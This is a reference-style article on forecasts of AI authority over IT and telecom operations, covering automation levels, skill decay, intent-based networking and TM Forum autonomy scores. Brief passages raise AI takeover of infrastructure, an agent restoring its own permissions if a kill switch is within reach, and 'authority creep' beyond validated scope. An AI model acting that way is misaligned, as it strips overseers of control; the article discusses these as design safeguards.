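# Forecasts of AI authority over IT and infrastructure operations

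## What it means to give AI authority over operations

Operations is the work of keeping computer systems, and the physical equipment that computers run, in service once built. Network engineers, system administrators, site reliability engineers and control-room operators all do much the same tasks. They monitor systems for trouble, diagnose faults, restore services that have gone down, and make changes to fix problems, install new software or add capacity. For about a decade vendors and analysts have forecast that artificial intelligence will take over most of this work while people handle the exceptions. How far that goes also matters to whether an AI system could one day seize power from people, because it would have to control networks, clouds and power plants, among other things.

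Companies automate operations mainly because there is too much work for engineers to handle. Malik (2026), in *From Reactive to Autonomous*, describes a cloud network at Microsoft, his employer, with over 12 million devices and about 3,000 incidents a day. Common kinds of incident took 10.2 hours on average to resolve. If every incident took that long, nearly 1,300 would be open at any moment. Engineers also cause outages. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, cites classic studies that put operators' actions among the prominent sources of failure. Google's *AI in SRE* (site reliability engineering) adds a newer reason. Programmers who write code with AI change live systems faster, and the clues to a fault now lie in petabytes of unstructured data that older automation cannot fully handle.

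### Authority, capability and deployment

Delegated authority is what a system may change in a live environment without a new human decision. Zhao and colleagues build this into their model of an AI agent, a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal over several steps. At each moment the agent can make a query, run a test, take an action, escalate to a person, or stop. It may take only actions that people have allowed in advance. More evidence can make the agent's diagnosis more certain, but it cannot add to the allowed actions.

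Authority is distinct from capability, which is what a system could do if someone let it. A model that can write a perfect repair command but has only read access has no authority to repair anything. Both differ from deployment, which is whether a company has installed the system. A tool can run in every data centre a company owns and only summarise alerts. Claims about AI in operations can easily confuse the three, and the gap between them is large. Of the 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, only two could change a service without asking for approval.

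### Five steps

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, drew up scales of machine authority decades before language models were used in IT operations. The best-known scale has ten levels and goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of remote control for undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. At level 1 the computer gives no help with the decision. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the idea in 2000 by dividing the work into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which a designer can automate to a different degree.

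Five steps are enough for operations, and they match the ten levels roughly.

| Step | What the system may do | What people do | Level out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Read data, raise alerts, trace a cause | Choose the fix and carry it out | 1 |
| Recommend | Propose a fix | Decide, then carry it out | 2 to 4 |
| Act after approval | Carry out a fix once a person agrees | Approve each action before it happens ("human in the loop") | 5 |
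| Act, with review by exception | Act at once, inside limits | Set the limits, look at flagged cases, check afterwards ("human on the loop") | 6 to 8 |
| Act alone | Act with no planned human check | Nothing routine | 9 and 10 |

The boundary between the last two rows matters most. At level 7 the computer acts and always informs the person, at level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 it informs the person only if it decides to. So under review by exception, engineers have a check on the system if they write the rule that flags cases, but almost none if the system selects what they see, even if the company still employs reviewers.

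The scales now used for IT operations stop short of AI acting alone. At the top of Zhao and colleagues' scale, a system executes reversible actions that people have approved in advance, while people set policy and review exceptions. Malik calls his top generation "autonomous", but people still set the policy and act as auditors. In practice, calling a network "autonomous" usually means that people review only the exceptions.

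### One fault, five ways

Zhao and colleagues describe a fault that can run through all five steps. A company releases a new version of its payment service that keeps objects in memory without ever clearing them. As memory fills up, the program pauses more and more often to free some, which slows payments. The checkout page gets no answer in time and resends its requests, and the extra traffic slows payments further, until the service misses its response-time target and shoppers abandon their orders.

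A system that is only allowed to observe can measure the slowdown and raise an alert. A more capable system can also compare when memory use began to rise with the release history and identify the release responsible, but it has no more authority, and an engineer still has to take any action to fix the problem.

An AI system that is only allowed to recommend actions sends an engineer a proposal to return to the previous release, with the evidence attached. She checks the proposal and types the command herself.

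A system with authority to act after approval prepares the rollback (the return to the earlier state), shows the engineer which servers it will affect, and waits. When she presses a button, it carries out the rollback. If she is asleep, payments stay slow until she wakes up and approves it.

Under review by exception, the company has already listed "return to the previous release" as an action that needs no approval. The system rolls back a few servers, checks that their response times recover, rolls back the rest, and confirms that the queue of delayed payments has cleared. It wakes the engineer only if either check fails. Otherwise she reads the record in the morning.

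A system that acts alone restores the service by any means its access permits. It might roll back a release, turn off the checkout page's repeat requests, or rewrite the faulty code and release the fix itself. Nobody has the job of reading the record of its actions, so people learn of a bad choice when customers complain.

The diagnosis could be identical in all five versions, and so could the model that makes it. Only the permission differs.

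Software can also have far more permission than intelligence. Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many servers, has controllers that continually compare a system's actual state with the desired one and correct the difference. They routinely restart programs that have died, without anyone's approval. In the payment example, a restart would speed up payments temporarily by clearing the memory, but the leak would fill it again. In the "rule-based" generation of Malik's history of cloud operations, software carries out fixed responses to known faults by itself. In the "AI-assisted" generation that follows, software analyses much more but engineers make the decisions again, which makes it slower than the old rules on familiar faults. The word "autonomous" is therefore imprecise by itself, because it can describe both a script that restarts one server and an agent that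 can reconfigure a continent's network.

### What the steps leave out

Two systems on the same step can hold very different amounts of power, partly because they differ in coverage. An agent under review by exception might roll back five servers or every payment server in the world at once. The second action has a much larger blast radius, which is the largest set of systems that one wrong action can harm. Malik reports that Microsoft's agents went from handling 12 categories of incident alone to 47 in six months, without any change of step. Coverage also affects how to read success rates. His agents resolved 96.6% of "qualified" incidents without a person, but the network operator decides which incidents qualify.

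Whether anyone can undo the action also matters. Returning to an earlier release is normally reversible, unlike deleting the only copy of some data. But suppose the leaky release had also changed the format in which the service stores payments. The old release might then be unable to read the new records, and going back would turn a slow service into a broken one. Zhao and colleagues warn that a procedure that resolved one incident may become unsafe after a change to the system's architecture or storage. A list of "safe" actions can therefore go out of date.

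Giving an AI authority also means deciding who can withdraw it and how quickly. Zhao and colleagues require a kill switch at their top level. The switch has to be out of the system's reach, because an agent with write access to the permission rules could restore its own permissions. A company that switches the system off needs somebody who can still do the work. Authority can also grow without being granted, when a system without proper boundaries gradually takes actions beyond the scope that engineers validated. Malik calls this "authority creep."

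### The skill to step in

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) gave the classic reason to doubt that such a person will exist. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits.

She argued that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of the remaining tasks. The operator must check that the automation is working and take over when it isn't, which requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but after long enough watching a machine do it, he may overshoot and correct like a novice. His knowledge fades too, because people recall what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. He also lacks a current picture of the process.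 Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has to act quickly has no time for that. Since something is usually wrong when he takes over, he needs to be better than average when he has had the least practice.

Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Alarms can do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, a person cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether they look acceptable. Automation can also hide a fault by correcting for it until the correction no longer suffices.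 For example, a controller that keeps restarting the leaking payment service keeps response times tolerable but does not fix the leak. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training people.

Other research from then and later fits her account. In the same year, the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs that combine very high responsibility with very little to do. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reported an experiment on a simulated control task, in which people recovered worse from an automation failure if the automation had removed them from carrying out the task. People and software also did worse when they drew up options together than when either did so alone, which is evidence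 against treating the recommending step as a safe middle course.

The argument applies unevenly to software. Bainbridge thought a system should stop itself where stopping is simple and cheap, and rolling back a release is often that kind of stop. She also granted that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers, which describes an engineer reading yesterday's record fairly well. Her argument is strongest during an incident in a system that has to keep running while someone repairs it, such as a power grid or, in her example, an aircraft in flight.

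Operations engineers are now having this argument about their own work. Reed (2026), in *The Ironies of AI²*, raised it at a conference session on software incidents. InfoQ (2026) reported a list of risks from the firm Uptime Labs, including that responders join an incident after AI has done much of the initial investigation, and that people remain responsible for decisions they no longer have the expertise to make. A practitioner's post from Great Circle (2026) describes a loss that doesn't take years, in which engineers who leave work on a service to the AI miss odd readings they would have spotted if they had worked on it the week before. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) considers a future in which agents do the junior jobs that would have trained the next generation of experts. Bainbridge had already worried that the automated plants of her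 day relied on the skills of former manual operators.

How much skill people lose is less clear. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects studies of sustained AI use that report fading skills, weaker vigilance and over-reliance. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) interprets such evidence more cautiously. It treats one recent result on how people form skills as relevant, but not as an estimate of how far the ability to check a particular task declines over the long term. For operations engineers, the worry still rests largely on reasoning like Bainbridge's and on practitioners' reports. Data-centre managers seem to be losing some of their optimism about AI. In Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026), 40% named fewer human errors as a potential benefit of AI, down 11 percentage points in a year, though the survey measured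 expectations rather than skill.

Rules that require human oversight tend to rely on people having the skill to provide it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) contrasts this with Green's 2022 review of 41 government policies on human oversight of algorithms. Green concluded that people largely cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can create a false sense of security.

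Malik mentions skill loss only as a concern that engineers raise, under the heading of cultural resistance. His remedy is to recast engineers as people who teach and govern AI systems, but this doesn't explain how they would stay able to fix a network. He also counts the 40% of on-call time that engineers recovered as a gain. On Bainbridge's account, some of that time gave them the practice they needed to be able to step in.

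She suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, time on a simulator, though operators can't use a simulator to practice for a fault that nobody has thought of. Economists have begun to model the same choice as an investment. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* models a firm that keeps its workers engaged, even though this lowers current output, because engagement builds the skill the firm will need when the AI fails. For the payment service, that would mean having engineers diagnose some of the slowdowns by hand, even though a system could fix them sooner and the company would lose a few orders each time.

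## 2017 to 2023: forecasts of networks that configure themselves

IBM promised computers that would run themselves sixteen years before networking companies made the same promise about networks. It launched its initiative in October 2001. eWeek's *IBM Pushes Autonomic Computing* described it as a way to build self-managing systems that need little or no human interaction. Paul Horn, IBM's director of research, took the word "autonomic" from the part of the nervous system that keeps people breathing without thinking about it. The IBM executive Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2005) said the forces behind the computer industry's growth were also making its systems almost exponentially more complex, and more expensive to manage.

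IBM soon reduced the idea to four abilities: a system should configure itself, repair itself, tune its own performance and protect itself from attack. IBM started with performance tuning in its DB2 database, according to *AI for Next Generation Computing* (2022), a review of the field.

Jeff Kephart, who helped lead the research at IBM, looked back on its first decade in a conference talk, *Autonomic Computing* (2011). He described a prototype in which several applications shared a pool of servers. Each application had a manager program that estimated how fast it would answer customers with one server, two servers and so on, given the current demand. The manager converted those speeds into money using the terms people had set in the customers' service contracts. A central program then moved servers between applications to maximize the total value, ΣUᵢ(sᵢ), where sᵢ is the number of servers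 that application i receives and Uᵢ(sᵢ) is the value of those servers to the application.

About 100 IBM researchers worked on the subject, and by 2011 Kephart had counted over 8,000 papers and more than 200 patents. He called the decade fruitful, but he knew of few prototypes that combined several of the four abilities. Most of the progress was in tuning. The computer scientist David Patterson had warned of this, because benchmarks drive innovation and nearly all of them measure speed. A few researchers had proposed tests of how well a system configures or repairs itself, but that work had mostly stalled. Research on how people would work with self-managing systems, which was Bainbridge's subject, had never been common and died out in 2006.

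Many large software systems still needed expensive human intervention, according to the industry report *Adopting Autonomic Computing Capabilities in Existing Large-Scale Systems* (2018). Kephart had already suggested that the burden of building self-managing systems might pass to cloud providers, because Google, Amazon and Facebook could use highly standardised systems and companies that moved to the cloud ran less equipment themselves. The automatic restarts in Kubernetes are one kind of self-repair that became routine.

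### From a goal to device settings

Networks had many of the problems that IBM described. Engineers traditionally configure each router, switch and firewall separately, by typing commands into it. *Hype Cycle for Enterprise Networking, 2023*, a yearly review of networking technologies by the market research firm Gartner, attributes over 80% of network problems to improper configuration and change management.

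Intent-based networking is software that turns a stated goal into device settings and keeps checking that the network meets the goal. The word "intent" came from researchers trying to apply the autonomic idea to networks. *Intent-Based Networking* (Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022), also known as RFC 9315, defines intent as a set of goals and outcomes that someone declares without specifying how to achieve them. The definition excludes a firewall rule such as "deny traffic to these addresses unless it comes from those", because the person who writes it has already worked out the method. The definition reflects the consensus of a group at the Internet Research Task Force, but it is not an internet standard.

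Suppose a company wants visitors to have internet access in all its offices but never to reach the payroll system. An engineer gives the network software that goal, but the software may need clarification before it can act. For example, a contractor who maintains the payroll program might be using the visitors' Wi-Fi, and somebody has to decide which part of the goal applies to him.

The next step is translation, in which the software works out which devices belong to visitors, which servers run payroll, and which paths connect them. The resulting design might carry visitors' traffic on a separate virtual network and have the firewalls block that network from the payroll servers. The software then writes each device's settings in the format that device accepts.

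To activate the plan, the system sends the settings in a sensible order, so that the firewall rules are in place before the visitors' Wi-Fi comes on. It also confirms that each device has accepted the settings.

In the last step, the software continuously compares what the network does with what the company wanted. Six months later, for example, another team might move payroll to a new server with a new address. The firewalls would still protect the old address, but a visitor could reach the new one. Clemm and colleagues call this "intent drift". Software that stored only the firewall rule would miss the problem because the rule is still there, while software that stored the goal can detect it and write a new rule.

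At that moment the software could alert an engineer, propose the new rule and wait for approval, or install the rule itself. Clemm and colleagues describe an inner loop that observes, analyses and reconfigures without human involvement, and an outer loop in which people read reports and revise their goals. This is review by exception, but a product can perform every other step and still leave the final change to an engineer.

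The design also gives a lot of power to whoever states the goals, because one sentence can reconfigure every device. Clemm and colleagues warn that a mistaken goal, or one an insider has forged, could spread harm through the whole network. They want the software to be able to return to an earlier safe state, and suggest keeping security goals at a deeper level that routine operations cannot modify.

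### The forecasts and how they turned out

In June 2017 Cisco, which said its equipment carried most of the world's internet traffic, launched its intent-based products (Cisco, 2017). It said that 75 organisations, including NASA, were already running early field trials, and that the new system cut network setup time by 67% and operating costs by 61%. Those figures came from an initial analysis of the trials and from Cisco's internal tests, months before customers could buy the complete system. Cisco had scheduled the component that does the continuous checking for November.

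Juniper, a competitor, promoted a similar ambition as the "self-driving network", a phrase that academic researchers also used. Research accelerated too. Clemm and colleagues counted 411 papers on intent in networking over about a decade, 153 of them from 2020 and 2021.

Gartner popularised the term "intent-based networking" early in 2017 and issued several dated forecasts. Some appear in Munch, To and colleagues' *Gartner Analysis & Predictions* (December 2017), and others in a slightly earlier Network Computing article, *Gartner: CLI Use Will Dwindle By 2020*. CLI is the command-line interface, where engineers type commands. In 2019 Cisco asked 2,000 IT leaders and network strategists how they expected their own networks to develop, and Mobile Europe reported the answers in *A third of IT leaders expect fully intent-based networks by 2021*. All these forecasts concern networks that companies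 run for their own use, since telecom operators grade theirs on a separate scale of autonomy levels.

The table compares these forecasts mainly with Gartner's 2023 review, and with a later Gartner forecast reported by the trade site APMdigest, which included an estimate of how much network work companies had automated by mid-2023.

| Forecast | Source | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers who manage hundreds of devices will be expected to manage 1 million by 2020 | Cisco, June 2017 | Untestable | The wording fixes neither who expects it nor what counts as managing |
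| Over 1,000 large enterprises will use intent-based systems in production by 2020, up from under 15 | Munch and colleagues, December 2017 | Missed | Fewer than 1,000 full deployments, at companies of any size, in 2023 |
| 10% of enterprises will use intent-driven tools, up from none (no year in the article) | Network Computing, before 2018 | Missed as of 2023 | Under 1% of the potential market in 2023 |
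| 35% of IT leaders expect fully intent-based networks within two years | Mobile Europe, 2019 | Missed | Under 1% in 2023 |
| The command line will be the main interface for 30% of network teams by 2020, down from 85% | Network Computing, before 2018 | Untestable, probably missed | Under 10% of enterprises had automated more than half of their network activities by mid-2023 |
| 55% of organisations will use network automation tools by 2021, up from under 15% | Munch and colleagues, December 2017 | Untestable | Gartner's 2023 review gives no share, and one script could count as use |
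| 30% of enterprises will automate more than half of their network activities by 2026 | APMdigest, 2024 | Open | Needs a new count on the same measure |

Gartner's forecast of 1,000 large enterprises is the easiest to judge, because Gartner later published its own count. The analyst Andrew Lerner co-wrote the 2017 forecast and wrote the 2023 entry. The later count includes only full deployments, in which software translates a high-level goal into configuration. A looser definition would give a higher number, but it would also include many of the products whose marketing Gartner told its clients in 2023 to "tune out". Lerner had also written in early 2017 that the technology would not be mainstream for several years, which was a better forecast than the numerical one.

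Cisco's survey shows how unreliable self-reports can be. In 2019, 4% of respondents said their networks were already intent-based, yet in 2023 Gartner estimated that under 1% of the potential market had adopted the technology. The respondents may have come from unusually advanced companies, but more likely they had bought products with the label. In the same survey, 41% claimed at least one instance of software-defined networking, an older approach in which a central program controls many devices, but Gartner estimated in 2023 that under 1% of the target market used products that met the technical definition. Vendors used both terms loosely, and respondents could easily have done the same.

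Cisco's forecast of a million devices per engineer can't be tested as written, but it was far-fetched. It required at least a thousandfold increase within three years, from a starting point of hundreds of devices per engineer. Most companies don't have a million devices. At that ratio, a dozen engineers would run the whole Microsoft cloud network that Malik described, and each would be responsible for about 250 incidents a day.

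The command-line forecast is harder to judge. Engineers can stop using the command line and still configure everything by hand on a vendor's web page, so a low level of automation in 2023 doesn't prove that they were still typing commands. It does suggest that most companies had not made the change Gartner had in mind, from configuring devices one by one to controlling them centrally by policy.

Gartner may well have been right that more than half of organisations would use automation tools, even if under 10% of enterprises automated most of their network work. A company that backs up its router settings with a nightly script uses automation. The number of companies that own a tool is therefore a poor guide to how much of the work the tool does, and a worse one to how much it is allowed to do without human approval.

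### Was there anything new in it?

Network engineers had doubts from the beginning. Ivan Pepelnjak, who writes and teaches about networking, argued in *Intent-Based Hype* (2017) that engineers were already telling devices what to do without specifying how. An engineer who switches on OSPF, a protocol that routers use to find each other and share routes, doesn't tell the router how to discover a neighbour. Pepelnjak agreed that configuring devices one at a time was wrong, but he thought that vendors were selling another layer of abstraction under a grander name, and that new layers create new problems. There was no standard language for stating goals, so a company could become locked in to one vendor's system. Engineers could also state only the goals that the vendor had thought of.

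A reader asked Pepelnjak what such a network would do if a business gave it conflicting goals. He answered that it would do whatever the vendor thought was a good idea, and added, "You're just replacing your engineers with vendor's programmers." When software chooses how to meet a goal, engineers lose some of their authority over the network to the people who wrote the software, who have never seen that network.

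Another reader defended the idea with an analogy he had heard from the computer scientist David Cheriton. Early programmers had to keep track of individual memory locations. Later languages hid those details, and today someone can ask a database for every record containing "Bob" without knowing where the records are. In his view, networking was still partway through that progression, so the need was real, but he was not very optimistic that this attempt would succeed. Pepelnjak replied that these were all layers of abstraction and that people should call them that.

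The payroll example gives some support to the view that intent-based networking is more than a new name, because software that keeps the goal can notice a breach that a fixed rule would miss. Pepelnjak had a good answer when he returned to the subject three years later in *Intent-Based Networking: Another Victim of Sturgeon's Law*. By then people were defining an intent-based system by three features: abstraction, continuous validation and automatic repair. He wrote that any decent routing protocol has all three. Routers were finding other paths around broken cables without human help long before 2017.

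Pepelnjak described an older tool, Cariden MATE, that could analyse a network and work out better settings for it. Cariden's engineers told him that nobody in their right mind let it change the network automatically. Companies deliberately limited it to proposing changes, which a person reviewed before they went to the devices. Pepelnjak was relying on what a few engineers had told him about one product, but if they were right, a better way to state goals would have done little to change the companies' minds.

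A commenter who said he was trying to sell intent-based networking for a large vendor agreed with Pepelnjak for a different reason. He wrote that continuous checking and automatic repair have to work across equipment from many vendors, so the customer must do some of the work of connecting it, and that only the customer knows its own business processes.

David Erickson, chief executive of the vendor Forward Networks, conceded in *A Practical Approach to IBN and Improved IT Automation* (2019) that "intent-based networking" was poorly defined and that too many companies had taken over the term, a practice Clemm and colleagues later called "intent-washing". He made the narrower claim that software can calculate from a network's settings which paths the network would allow, including paths that no traffic has yet taken, and so find a mistake before it causes an outage. Predicting how an existing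 design will behave is easier than inventing a design to meet a goal, and he said that the successful projects were automating the checks and much less of the design.

Forward Networks sells that kind of checking, so Erickson had a commercial reason to make that distinction. Still, he was admitting that customers were not succeeding with the feature that made the idea appealing, a network that configures itself.

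### The parts that spread

Gartner's 2023 review broadly confirmed his account. Few products performed the whole sequence from goal to continuous correction, and companies were adopting pieces of it, such as automated configuration, validation of settings, and monitoring that checks whether a network is behaving as intended. Vendors were also adding features that recommend fixes. Each of these can save engineers a lot of work while leaving the decisions to them.

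A network digital twin is a software model of a live network that engineers can use to test changes before making them. Gartner estimated that under 1% of the potential market used the technology in 2023. It listed Forward Networks among the vendors and network teams' lack of trust in the models among the obstacles to adoption. Engineers who don't trust a model to predict the effect of a change are unlikely to let software act on its predictions.

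The big success was software-defined wide-area networking, or SD-WAN, which connects a company's branch offices. Network Computing reported that SD-WAN had just over 2,000 customers, and that Gartner expected its share of projects to replace the relevant equipment to rise from under 2% to more than 40% by 2018. By 2023 Gartner estimated that it had about 120,000 customers and more than half of the potential market. These figures don't show whether the 2018 target was met, but adoption did rise, as Gartner had forecast.

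SD-WAN also delegates some decisions to the equipment. A branch may have both a private line and an ordinary internet connection. If the private line slows down, the equipment can immediately move video calls to the other connection, within rules the company has set, without anyone approving the switch. This is a closed loop on a small scale. A bad choice usually means poor calls at one office for a while, and the equipment can move the traffic back. People still write the rules that apply to every branch, where a mistake would do far more damage.

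SD-WAN also had commercial advantages. Lerner said it often saved 40% or more compared with traditional equipment, and a company can install it one office at a time. Full intent-based networking worked only in new networks or in very uniform ones built in a prescribed way. Kephart had likewise observed in 2011 that firms with standardised systems were best placed to automate. Most companies have old networks with years of exceptions, and it's hard to state the intent behind a firewall rule if the person who wrote it has left. Gartner also noted that simpler tools delivered part of the benefit with less effort.

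Gartner estimated that a complete system could cut the time needed to deliver network infrastructure by 50% to 90%, and the number and length of outages by about half. It also said that the actual impact had been limited because few companies had adopted one.

Gartner's Hype Cycle charts technologies from early excitement, through a "trough of disillusionment", to routine use. In July 2023 it showed intent-based networking sliding into the trough and marked software-defined networking as obsolete. "AI networking" was at the peak, helped by vendors' marketing and the excitement over ChatGPT. Analysts place technologies on the curve by judgement, but the order fits Pepelnjak's complaint that the industry adopts a new term when the last one disappoints.

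Gartner's forecast for 2026 improves on most of the earlier ones because it concerns how much of their network work companies have automated rather than which products they own. Reaching 30% would mean that, in about three years, the share of companies that have automated more than half of that work at least triples. But if a task counts as automated when an engineer starts a script and watches it run, a company could reach that level without letting its network change any settings on its own.

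## 2019 to 2026: telecom operators and their autonomy levels

Telecom operators have tried to measure which parts of the work people do and which parts the system does. This is closer to a measure of delegated authority than the share of work they automate. In May 2019 TM Forum, an industry body of operators and their suppliers, published a scale of network autonomy from level 0 to level 5. *Autonomous Networks* (Boasman-Patel, Sun and colleagues, 2019) presented it as a common yardstick. The co-editors came from Huawei, China Mobile and Orange, so one of the operators that now announce the highest scores helped write the scale, as did one of its suppliers.

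The scale divides operations into five activities. Awareness means collecting data and noticing changes, and intent, as in intent-based networking, means the goal.

| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1 | Shared | People | People | People | People |
| 2 | System | Shared | People | People | People |
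| 3 | System | System | Shared | Shared | People |
| 4 | System | System | System | System | Shared |
| 5 | System | System | System | System | System |

At level 2 the system makes changes, but people decide on them, either individually or by writing a rule in advance. Level 4 roughly matches review by exception. At level 5 the system also sets its own goals, which goes further than the scales for IT operations described earlier.

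Level 3 is the vague level, because "shared" could mean that an engineer approves every decision or that the system decides the easy cases alone. 3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks, uses a similar table. According to the copy in iTecSpec's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*, the 3GPP standard leaves open how people and the system divide a shared task. Two networks at level 3 can therefore differ on whether a person must approve decisions.

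The original table also limits levels 1 to 4 to "select scenarios", a detail that operators' announcements tend to omit. Only level 5 applies to all scenarios. A scenario is one job in one part of the network, such as handling faults in the base stations. An operator that announces level 4 is usually describing one such job, according to Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026).

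### A base station at night

Switching off base stations to save energy is one of the most developed scenarios. Radio networks use about 75% of the industry's energy, according to GSMA Intelligence's *Green networks*. A site often has several cells, on different frequencies, that cover the same area. One provides basic coverage and the others add capacity at busy times. At three in the morning the basic cell can usually carry all the traffic, so the others can be switched off. The risk is that an unexpected rise in traffic slows connections, or that some phones lose their signal.

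At level 2, an engineer writes the rules and the system applies them. For example, she might pick a group of sites and have the system switch off their extra cells between midnight and 5 a.m. whenever traffic is below a set limit. The system measures the traffic and switches the cells back on if it passes the limit. The engineer has to anticipate exceptions, such as a concert ending late near one of the sites.

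At level 3, the system forecasts traffic at each cell and proposes which cells to switch off and when, and an engineer reviews and confirms the proposal. Huawei's *RAN Energy Efficiency Optimization*, a set of slides on the Thai operator AIS, gives an example in which one cell could sleep from 23:00 to 5:00. The system predicted that average download speed would fall only from 61.36 to 61.27 megabits per second.

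At level 4 she states a goal, such as saving as much energy as possible without letting download speeds fall below a minimum. The system chooses the cells, hours and traffic limits, sends the commands, checks the effect and reverses changes that make service worse. She reads its reports and can still overrule its choice of cells.

The checking matters most here, and Entel Peru's *ANL Assessment and evidences* (2026) describes it in detail. Every day the system combines measures such as download speed and dropped calls into one weighted score. If the score has improved enough since the previous week, the system raises the traffic limit so that cells sleep more often, and if it has fallen enough, the system lowers the limit. A separate test, which can overrule this, uses each measure's recent average, μ, and usual variation, σ. If the latest value is at or below μ − 2σ, the system treats service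 as damaged and becomes more cautious, even if the weighted score alone would have raised the limit. (For a measure such as dropped calls, where higher is worse, the test would have to run the other way.) The log for 31 December 2025 lists more than a dozen settings that the system had marked as failures because signal quality, coverage or speed had worsened.

Entel's system sends its commands automatically, but TM Forum validated it at level 3.39 rather than 4. One likely reason is that a person still checks whether each area has met its target.

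Mistakes in this job are small. In one case on the AIS slides, phones had more trouble moving between cells after an energy-saving change, and the system undid the change a day later. The gains are also modest. In June 2025, the Danish operator TDC NET received the world's first level 4 validation, for a system that Ericsson runs for it under a managed service contract. The system cut the energy used per gigabyte sent by about 5% and saved an estimated 800 megawatt-hours in 2024, according to Converge Digest's *Ericsson and TDC NET Achieve Level 4 Autonomy Certification from TM Forum*.

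### How an operator gets a score

Operators score a scenario with a questionnaire, which TM Forum introduced in 2024. Each question covers one task and offers three or four answers. For example, when the task is deciding which cells to switch off, an operator gets 4 points if the system chooses alone, 3 if a person has to confirm, 2 if the system follows fixed rules and 0 if people decide. The final score is a weighted average of the points.

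On Huawei's scoring sheet for AIS, deciding and executing count for 10% each. The other 80% covers interpreting the goal, collecting data, forecasting, diagnosing and drafting solutions. A system with top marks in those areas would score a little over 3 even if people made every decision and typed every command. In the questionnaire for base-station faults, deciding and executing together count for 15%. A system scoring 3.2 could therefore change thousands of cells by itself or, in principle, have no write access.

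The questions also concern who does each task, not how often the system is wrong or how many customers a mistake cuts off, so an outage caused by the automation would not by itself lower the score.

Operators usually score themselves, often with a supplier's help. *China Mobile customizes AN Methodology to slash 5G OpEx* (Tanner, 2021) describes an evaluation system that China Mobile and Huawei built for the operator's 31 subsidiaries, for use once or twice a year. The slides behind AIS's top score for energy saving are marked "Huawei Confidential". According to TM Forum's *Telco industry further standardizes autonomous network assessment*, Qian Bing, a research director at China Telecom, expected every operator to reach level 4 by 2025 if they assessed themselves, unless outsiders reviewed the results.

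TM Forum has offered such a review since June 2025, as it announced in *DTW Ignite* (2025). Its *ANLAV Report* (2025) covers Globe, an operator in the Philippines, which gave itself 3.41 for handling base-station faults. The reviewer judged that Globe's evidence showed well-automated repair tickets but no system working from stated goals, and cut the score to 3.23.

The review removes some inflation, but it was lenient in places. External power failures made up 68% of Globe's faults from January to October 2025. The reviewer accepted the top mark for carrying out repairs in that category, while noting that a concrete example would be helpful. For cut fibre cables, the top mark was based on software that locates the cut and writes a precise work order for a technician, who then mends the cable. This automation is useful, but issuing a work order is a different kind of authority from changing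 the network.

Some evidence comes from outside the industry body. In *Release of the Autonomous Networks Level 4 Industry Blueprint*, the test laboratory EANTC recalled giving a Huawei system 4.0 for setting up services, 3.6 for handling faults and 3.8 for optimisation. It was testing a supplier's product, so the scores don't establish how much any operator lets the product do. Some of the most impressive results from live networks also come from suppliers. Verdict's *Level 4 automation will dramatically improve telco networks* reported that, according to a Huawei figure gathered from its Chinese customers, the time needed to find the cause of a home broadband fault had dropped from 1.5 hours to one minute.

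### Targets and claims

Operators' early forecasts were too optimistic. In a 2018 report by the research firm Analysys Mason, cited by Boasman-Patel and colleagues, 56% of operators had little or no automation in their networks, yet a third expected to have automated over 80% of their network operations by 2022. No later survey seems to have used the same measure, but in a TM Forum survey reported in 2026, only 21% of operators rated themselves at level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier.

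The operators in TM Forum's programme set more cautious targets for level 4, aiming to reach it between 2025 and 2027 in some parts of their networks. In June 2025 TM Forum reported that China Telecom wanted level 4 in 40% of its "high-value scenarios" by the end of the year. China Mobile rated itself at level 3.2 across such scenarios in 2023 and was aiming for level 4 next, according to TM Forum's *China Mobile achieves Level 4 AN in network operation center*.

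China Mobile has since reached level 4 for certain tasks, some of them only in certain provinces. Its subsidiaries in Henan and Guangdong have validated scores of 4.0 for handling faults in their internet-protocol networks. China Mobile Anhui (2025) gave itself the top mark on every question about energy saving. The parent company also says it has reached level 4 in setting up services and monitoring changes, according to TelecomTV's *China Mobile Pioneers the Digital-Intelligent Future*. Developing Telecoms' *China Mobile's EVP Li Huidi* reported that in 2026 the company's system for tracing faults across several parts of the network at once was in provincial pilots and had not yet been rolled out nationally. The pilots served 110 million users and cut repair times by 25%.

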